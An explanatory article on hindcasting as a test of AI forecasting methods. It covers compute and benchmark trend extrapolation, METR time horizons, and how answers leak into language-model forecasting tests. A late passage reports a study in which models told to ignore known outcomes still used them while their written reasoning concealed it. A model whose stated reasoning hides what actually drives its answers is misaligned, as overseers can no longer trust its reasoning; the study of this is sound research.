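# Hindcasting in AI forecasting: testing a method against the past

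## What a hindcast is and how to set one up

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on the past. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only what people could have known on that date, lets it forecast, and compares the result with what happened. *WGI AR5 glossary EN* (2018), from the United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC, defines a hindcast as a forecast for a past period "using only information available before the beginning of the forecast". In work on AI, researchers run hindcasts on two kinds of forecast. The first extends a trend, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI models or in their scores on standard tests. The second, made by language models or crowds of people, assigns probabilities to world events.

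The alternative to a hindcast is a live test, in which forecasters record their forecasts before the outcome exists and are scored once it is known. They cannot see the answers in advance, but they have to wait a long time for the results. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, describes this problem in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A team that changes its agent's instructions today and enters it in a live tournament learns a few months later whether the change helped. By then the news, the mix of questions and the competing agents have all changed, and the team cannot rerun last quarter with the old instructions. FutureSearch can score the same change within hours on its own collection of 1,907 questions with known answers, for about $2,000 a run.

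### Where the method comes from

One of the earliest attempts to calculate the weather was a hindcast, because calculating by hand was slower than the weather itself. During the First World War, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out by hand how the weather over central Europe should have developed on the morning of 20 May 1910. His equations gave a pressure rise of 145 millibars in six hours at one point in Bavaria, where the actual pressure had hardly changed. According to a review in American Scientist (2007) of a book by Peter Lynch, Lynch later ran the same data and equations on a computer, reproduced the wrong answer, and traced it to a mismatch between the starting winds and pressures. With that mismatch removed, the model gave an essentially correct forecast. The main attraction of a hindcast is that the past case doesn't change, so anyone can run it again. A weakness is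 that Lynch already knew the actual pressure, so the corrected run is better evidence of what caused Richardson's error than of how well the model would forecast another day.

The word comes from the study of ocean waves. Arthur (1951), in *Wave Forecasting and Hindcasting*, explains that wartime researchers, prompted by the planned invasion of North Africa, found a way to predict waves from wind. After the war, engineers applied the method to old weather maps, which was called "hindcasting". At first they did this to get wave records for places that had none, not to test the method. Two forecasters and three clerks produced three years of records for the California coast in about four months. Arthur warned that each hindcast carries the errors of the forecasting method, and that the results are only as secure as their agreement with real observations. Checking that agreement is now the main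 purpose of hindcasting in most fields, though meteorologists also use the word in a narrower sense. ICPAC's *Glossary*, from an East African climate centre, defines a hindcast as a model run over a past period with no observations fed in along the way.

In finance, a hindcast is usually called a backtest. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives the example of an investor who believes a company is cheap when its market value is less than ten times last year's earnings. The investor lists every company that met this condition at each past date and works out what holding them would have earned. Econometricians speak of "pseudo-out-of-sample" tests, and some scientists of retrodiction, though that word also covers any theory that accounts for facts already known. When people or language models answer questions about world events as of a past date, it is often called pastcasting. *Introducing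 pastcasting a tool for forecasting practice* describes a website where people forecast questions that have already resolved, skip those whose answers they know, and search for information through a filter that excludes anything after the chosen date.

### What a hindcast is not

A curve's close fit to the data used to draw it does not test the curve, because whoever drew it chose its shape and slope to fit that data. With enough adjustable parameters, a curve can pass through any set of points. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) distinguish in-sample performance, which is measured on the data used to design a strategy, from out-of-sample performance, which is measured on other data. Only out-of-sample performance gives an investor much information about how the strategy will perform in the future.

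Backcasting sounds similar to hindcasting, but it is a planning method with no outcome to score. The planner describes a desired future, such as a city that uses half as much water, and works backwards to the policies that would lead there. John B. Robinson coined the term in 1982 in work on energy policy.

A hindcast is a forecast that nobody made at the time, so hindcasting also differs from grading forecasts that people wrote down years ago, which were a live test from the start. The distinction matters most when the forecaster is a person, because people cannot forget on request. As FutureSearch points out, a trader cannot say what they would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote, which is why investors judge traders on the returns they actually earned. A language model is closer to the trader than to a formula, which has nothing to forget.

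### The procedure

If a quantity measured every half year has the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, the tester can set the forecast date at the fourth measurement and have the method forecast the value one year later. Statisticians call the forecast date the forecast origin and the time from it to the forecasted value the horizon. It is best to choose both before seeing how the method does, because a forecast date just before a calm period makes almost any method look good.

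The next step is to establish what was knowable on the forecast date. Removing later rows from a table is not enough, because statistical agencies may have revised the earlier figures since. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, therefore calls for data as they stood at the time, revisions included. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it, since later values then affect the earlier ones. They also describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics for the current day. Those statistics are complete only at midnight, so staff who go home at five can't use the forecast as the test assumed. These are all cases of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster or shapes the test. With language models,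 such information can also leak through the wording of questions, search results and what the model absorbed in training.

Then the tester freezes the method, which means fixing the formula, the stretch of data it uses, the treatment of odd readings, and the score. Otherwise, someone who has seen the answer will make the remaining choices later, perhaps without noticing. In the example, the method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the readings and extends it. The line passes exactly through all four points and implies a doubling every half-year, which gives a value of 32 a year after the last reading.

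The next step is to compare the forecast with the held-out data, the readings from after the forecast date that the method has not seen. The true value is 64. The forecast was 32, one doubling too low, even though the method fit the earlier data perfectly. At the fitted pace, the quantity would have reached 64 half a year late.

Whether one doubling is a bad miss depends on how far off a simpler method would have been. The usual benchmark is the no-change forecast, which repeats the last reading. Here it gives 8 and misses by three doublings. Hewamalage and colleagues call this comparison essential because no method can truly beat the no-change forecast on a series that wanders at random, as stock prices nearly do, and any apparent win is luck. The no-change forecast is a weak benchmark for a quantity that has been growing fast. Beating it in the example shows that growth continued, which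 few people would have doubted, so a more elaborate method should also be compared with the plain doubling trend.

The result from a single forecast date may be a fluke. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that one outlier or sudden shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a better one. The tester therefore repeats the procedure from other dates. With an expanding window, each hindcast uses all the data up to its own forecast date. A sliding window has a fixed length, so the oldest reading is dropped each time a new one is added. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series, which have few readings to spare. The sliding window suits a process that has changed so much that its early data would mislead the forecaster.

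Suppose the reading between 8 and 64 was 16. The example then allows three hindcasts, each looking one year ahead:

| Readings used | True value a year later | Trend forecast | Miss, in doublings | No-change forecast | Miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 64 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

A tester who had stopped after two dates would have reported a flawless method. Three dates are still very few, and they overlap, since the year after the first date shares six months with the year after the second. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) gives another reason that more dates help less than their number suggests, which is that history took only one path and a method can suit that path by accident. Weather centres address this by running hindcasts over decades, according to the engineering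 society IEEE.

### Scoring numbers and probabilities

Testers often score numerical forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. The trend's misses of 0, 0 and 1 have squares that average 0.33, so its RMSE is 0.58 doublings. The no-change forecast missed by 2, 2 and 3, so its RMSE is 2.38. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, which is why the trend's RMSE is higher than its average miss of 0.33 doublings. Doublings are a fairer measure for anything that grows by multiplying, because an RMSE in the quantity's own units would keep rising with the level of the series even if the method got no worse. In those units, the trend's last miss is 32 and its RMSE is about 18.5.

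A forecast of an event is usually a probability, and the usual score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so one answer is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Over many questions, someone who says 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time averages 0.16. Saying 0.5 to everything takes no knowledge and always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a natural baseline. The base rate is often a harder baseline to beat. If 30 per cent of the events in a set happen, for example, saying 0.3 every time scores 0.21.

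*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on up to 1,417 questions from late 2025 and reported Brier scores from 0.131 to 0.165. The Brier score barely reflects differences between probabilities near 0 or near 100 per cent. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent both score under 0.001, although the first is ten times as high.

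### Trying many methods on the same past

Suppose an analyst is unhappy with the missed doubling and tries a dozen other curves. Eventually one bends upwards enough to reach 64. Its hindcast looks perfect, but the analyst has now used the 64 to choose the curve, so that reading is no longer held-out data. This is called overfitting, and it can happen even when every run follows the rules, because the problem is in choosing among the runs.

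Bailey and colleagues calculated how large the effect is for trading strategies. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the returns vary. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, but its ratio measured on one year of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If an analyst tries ten such strategies, the best one's measured ratio will be 1.57 on average, but its expected ratio on new data is still zero. The expected best ratio rises slowly with the number of strategies tried, N, and stays below √(2 ln N).

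A longer history helps, but not very much, because the scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, 45 independent tries are enough for the best worthless strategy to show a ratio of 1. A reader therefore needs to know how many versions the analyst tried, but Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report the number.

Holding back some data is the standard but partial remedy. The analyst has often seen the held-back years anyway, and can test one version after another on them. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), the same four mathematicians call the technique unreliable for investment backtests. The econometrician Francis Diebold, who helped devise a standard test for comparing forecasts, goes further in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012). He considers the test useful for that purpose,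 but for choosing between models he finds simpler comparisons on the full sample more compelling than pretending not to know part of it. His objection is strongest where data are scarce, because the model cannot learn from the readings held back.

Researchers can test a method on a future date only once. Leinweber and Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not exist yet. FutureSearch does something similar with its agents. It develops them on past questions, but accepts that a team can overfit any benchmark it keeps working against, so it treats live tournaments scored by other people as the definitive test.

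## Testing extrapolations of compute and benchmark trends

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a curve drawn through past measurements. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses hindcasts to compare six ways of doing this. Each method forecasts how frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, will score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

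### Six routes to a benchmark score

Each of the six methods starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, the number of calculations that went into training it. Two methods go straight from there to the benchmark score. They fit an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. The other four pass through a general measure of capability on the way. They fit a straight line from the date or compute, x, to the capability, z, and then an S-curve from capability to score:

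z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The tester estimates c, d, e and f from earlier models. This indirect method uses scarce data better, because the tester can fit the S-curve to every model and not just the few at the frontier.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' choices between two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. To forecast a benchmark with PC-1, they left that benchmark out of the combination and used only data from before the forecast date.

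Their data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, which gave three hindcasts with an expanding window. The typical misses (RMSE) for frontier models, with scores running from 0 to 1, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
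| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best route, from release date through PC-1, typically missed by about 8 percentage points, and the worst by about 20. The compute routes were given the actual training compute of the later models, which a real forecaster working a year ahead would not know. Release date still did better than compute in both comparisons that went through a capability measure.

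These rankings rest on very few frontier models, and some of the test windows were only two months long. The comparison also lacks a no-change forecast, which would repeat the last record and might do quite well over two months. The table is therefore better evidence about which route to prefer than about how much any route improves on a no-change forecast.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast about a year ahead. They chose it over PC-1, which had done slightly better, because release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly all leading models, while full sets of benchmark scores are not. They made a low forecast for models running in one simple scaffold, the software that lets a model type commands and edit files, and a high forecast based on the best published results. For SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in open-source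 software, the low and high forecasts for January 2026 were 54 and 87 per cent. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they were 55 and 66 per cent. The gap is narrower for Cybench probably because fewer people had worked on getting high scores on it.

Published scores can test only the high forecasts, because the low ones apply to a particular scaffold. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still its strongest model that January, so the forecast was about six points too high. The hindcasts typically missed by 9.5 points, so this is a good result for a forecast that looked much further ahead. However, it is only one outcome, on a benchmark where scores had little room left to rise.

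The direction of the error is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted the forecasts mostly to models that improved through larger training runs, but companies had just begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### When the trend changes

Reasoning models did make an extrapolation of a broader measure inaccurate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where α depends on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty, so a model is expected to score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose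 difficulty equals its capability. The paper found that frontier capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues then extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The extended line was slightly too low over the following year, and every model that set a new record after the forecast date was a reasoning model. They chose that date as the worst case, just before the shift to reasoning models, so we can't infer from this miss how large an error to expect from an ordinary starting date. But a forecaster in August 2024 would not have known that it was the worst case. Hindcasts from earlier dates would have looked fine, because the earlier data did not include the shift.

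Ho and colleagues used a computer to search the whole series for a break and found one in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a 1.95-fold acceleration that fell just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting one. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had more data and provided stronger evidence. It fitted eight curves to four measures of progress and compared their forecasts using an expanding window of past data, with a six-month horizon chosen beforehand as the main test. Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, forecast those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the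 others.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them directly. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### How the fitting window changes METR's trend

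The question of how much history to use also arises in the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

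Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues got 172 days when they used only models from 2023 on and left out the shortest tasks. An early version with only 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months. If the trend holds for two years, a 207-day doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 12, and a three-month doubling time multiplies it by more than 250.

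The choice of tasks matters too. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured many of the models again:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days (original scores for models before 2023) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but a few unusual models can dominate it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models made much of that easier gain in 2024, which may have made the 2024 trend look steeper than the underlying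 progress.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats them and found the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### Checking the trend against later models

Later models can be used to test both trends. In March 2025, METR estimated that the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. From there, doubling every seven months would give about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 31 hours. The slower trend was already too low by February 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95 per cent confidence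 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month doubling gives about 3 hours for February 2026 and the four-month doubling gives between 6 and 7, so only the faster trend falls inside the interval.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design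 new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The post on Planned Obsolescence also describes how its writer, who works at METR, chose between fitting windows. In January 2026, the writer forecast that the time horizon would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied 16 hours, the trend since 2024 implied 43, and the trend in 2025 alone implied 54. After the result for Opus 4.6, the writer raised the estimate to over 100 hours and concluded that the trend over the previous year would probably have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven.

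### Curves that agree about the past

The shape of the trend is harder to settle than its slope. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (steady doubling), two curves that can accelerate, one of them quadratic, and one that levels off. All four fit METR's revised data about equally well. On average, the straight line reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028, and the quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. Kwa and colleagues preferred steady doubling because it already fitted their 12 frontier models very well, and a curve with more adjustable parameters would be likely to overfit.

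Running an accelerating curve backwards is an easy way to check it. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is just under 12 doublings in a little over six years. If the last doubling took four months and each took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the curve puts GPT-2's level a little over seven years before o3, close to the actual gap. If each doubling took 20 per cent less time, the curve puts it almost 17 years before, in 2008. The past record is therefore evidence against strong acceleration over the whole period, but hardly against mild acceleration, and it cannot rule out a trend that only starts to accelerate later.

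This matters for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also maintains a model of when such systems will arrive. A co-author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, points out that changing a single parameter, which controls how quickly the doubling time shrinks, can move that model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for setting this parameter.

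Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the scenario depends on what one measures. According to a comment in tdo's LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85 per cent by the end of August 2025, when the actual best was 75. In November 2026, its authors argued that actual progress had moved ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, and calculated that this put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,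 compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that its task lengths at an 80 per cent success rate were more than 100 times too long.

### Compute

Extrapolating an early estimate of growth in training compute would have given too high a forecast, even though compute seems easier to extrapolate than a benchmark score, which has an upper limit. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Had that continued for six more years, compute would have grown by a factor of more than two million. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading language models grew by a factor of at least 10,000 from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2025, and cite a doubling time of 6 to 10 months.

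This comparison of growth rates is not a full hindcast, and the estimates cover different sets of models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a doubling every 3.4 months means that compute grows more than elevenfold every year, and that growth has to be funded. The recent trend was misleading for compute but the better guide for time horizons, so a rule such as "trust the last two years" would have worked only for time horizons.

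### Data that did not exist yet

All these hindcasts have a problem that cutting off the data at the forecast date does not solve. Researchers often measure old models years later, on tests that did not exist when the models came out. The leaderboard that Pimpale and colleagues used dates from 2024, so a forecaster in 2023 could not have used its scores. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. On a joint scale like that of Ho and colleagues, new results can shift the scores of old models unless the tester refits the whole scale for each forecast date.

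A hindcast of METR's trend can depend heavily on data produced after the forecast date. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks to extend the trend back to 2019, and substituted a similar model for the original GPT-3, which was no longer available. When METR revised its tasks in 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These changes make the trend steeper. A hindcast from the end of 2023 that uses the revised scores therefore starts from numbers that METR produced more than two years later.

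Hindsight can also enter through the choice of curves. The pair of lines that did best in Epoch AI's comparison has one line for reasoning models and one for all other models. The earliest forecast dates fall in the first half of 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so a forecaster then would have had no reason to draw a second line.

As with revised economic statistics, the remedy is to use the figures as they stood on the forecast date. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, so nobody can run such a test on them from an earlier date.

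## How the answer leaks into tests of language-model forecasters

A tester can refit a trend line or an economic model for each forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev explain in *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a working paper from Russia's central bank, that this isn't practical for a leading language model, because training a separate copy for every past date would cost too much. If a model forecasts the 2024 US election in a hindcast, its training text therefore probably includes the result. The answer can also leak through web search, which many forecasting systems can use, and through the choice of questions, because whoever picks them already knows the answers.

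The simplest precaution is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training ended. But the strongest models tend to have the most recent training data, so this leaves few questions, most of them about the first few months after training. Testers who want more questions have to use older ones and try to block the leaks.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare a hindcast to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. Answers leak in the same way when a tester keeps only questions that have resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A tester in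 2025 can use that question only because she had died, so a model that can tell the test is in 2025 can answer no without considering her health.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues had built one from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another team's dataset. Testers can avoid the flaw by keeping a question only if they could by now have confirmed every possible answer.

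The effect on an average score is probably small at these rates. According to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, Halawi's system had an average Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome) of 0.179, against 0.149 for a crowd of human forecasters. If 3.8 per cent of the questions were of ordinary difficulty and the system scored perfectly on them, its average would improve by about 0.007, roughly a quarter of its distance from the crowd.

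Questions written afterwards from news reports give away much more. The news rarely reports that something didn't happen, so a school closure in Nevada gets an article but schools staying open in Washington do not. One question in a dataset generated from news with a language model is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero, but the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective. Some questions are also likely to be missing. A company that closes in early 2025 soon drops out of the news, so the dataset is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year, which was zero.

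DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, was used to test how well a forecaster could do from a question's wording alone. It was trained on earlier news-based questions from the dataset and tested on later ones. It could not search, and its original training data predated the events. On yes/no questions, split evenly between the two answers, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. It reached up to 80 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people write and forecast questions, it was right only 55 and 59 per cent of the time. A high score on the news-based questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast.

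### Search results from after the forecast date

Forecasting systems that look up news need a search tool that excludes information from after the forecast date. Testers often rely on the search engine's date filter, but the date attached to a page may not apply to everything on it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the prize.

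The ranking of search results can also leak information. Search engines rank old pages with present-day software, which may favour topics that have since become important. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "Yamal" in early 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer, among the top five results. Such pages may contain nothing written after the forecast date, so checking each page would not reveal the problem. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect leakage in cases like these but cannot prove it.

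These examples are hand-picked. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and used a language model to write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google and 90 from DuckDuckGo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the forecast date) to 4 (reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also graded, the model's grades matched theirs 76 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

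| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the forecast date | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The share of questions with leaks depends on how many pages the tester collects, since one leaky page in a hundred is enough to count the question as leaky. An agent that reads only five pages would encounter fewer leaks. The share of leaky pages is also higher for older questions, because websites have had longer to update their pages. On Google it was 46 per cent for forecast dates in 2021 and 27 per cent for those in 2025.

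One question, with a forecast date in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile tracker first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing later, but whose box of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. The date printed on a page isn't always reliable either. A page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which shows that there was none by 2024.

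El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks improve forecasts. They chose 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. The questions were too recent for the model, gpt-oss-120b, to have learned the answers in training. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages graded 3 or 4 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

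A typical hindcast would gain less, because most questions have no page that reveals the answer. If the improvement of 0.134 applied to the 41 per cent of questions that have such a page on Google, and the others gained nothing, the average would improve by about 0.055. That may be too high, since the experiment supplied the leaky pages on their own, while a working system would find them among dozens of clean ones. But 0.055 is nearly twice the gap between Halawi's system and the human crowd.

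### What the model learned in training

Even with search switched off, a model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when they say the training data stops, and testers often treat every later event as unknown to the model. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee a clean test. The cutoff may not cover human feedback that the developer collects and trains on after the main round of training. Leaks can also come from the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

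The training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o may include information from after its stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials did not announce until 8 November. But newspapers had been discussing a November meeting since October, so the model could have guessed the date.

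Researchers can estimate a cutoff by asking a model about dated events and looking for a sudden drop in its accuracy. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, did this with 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news from 2021 to 2025. Some of their results were:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
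| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

A hindcast can leak answers when a model's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's seems to by about seven months. The knowledge of gpt-oss-120b ends before its stated cutoff, so that error is safe. The dates that models give when asked are the least useful. A tester who relied on the date gpt-oss-120b gives would test it on two years of events it had already learned about. A single cutoff date can also be misleading, because knowledge may fade in steps. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge drops at two points 22 months apart, and it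 still answered many questions about the months in between.

Some testers use events from before the model's cutoff and instruct it to ignore what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 or so had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

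The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 per cent, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of elections and wars makes their outcomes harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to write out their reasoning, to see whether a reader could spot the leaks. In nearly 99 per cent of cases, the reasoning from models trained to work through problems at length didn't refer to anything after January 2023. Yet these models scored 0.097 better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. The gap was 0.067 for the other models, whose reasoning contained slightly more such references. A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

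The older questions might have been easier. Li and colleagues checked this against early forecasts by people on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, a much smaller difference. But even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might do worse on the newer set, because those questions were at least two years away from January 2023, while the older ones were at most 16 months away.

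Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. DeepSeek may have learned the outcomes or only the news leading up to them, but both came long after January 2023.

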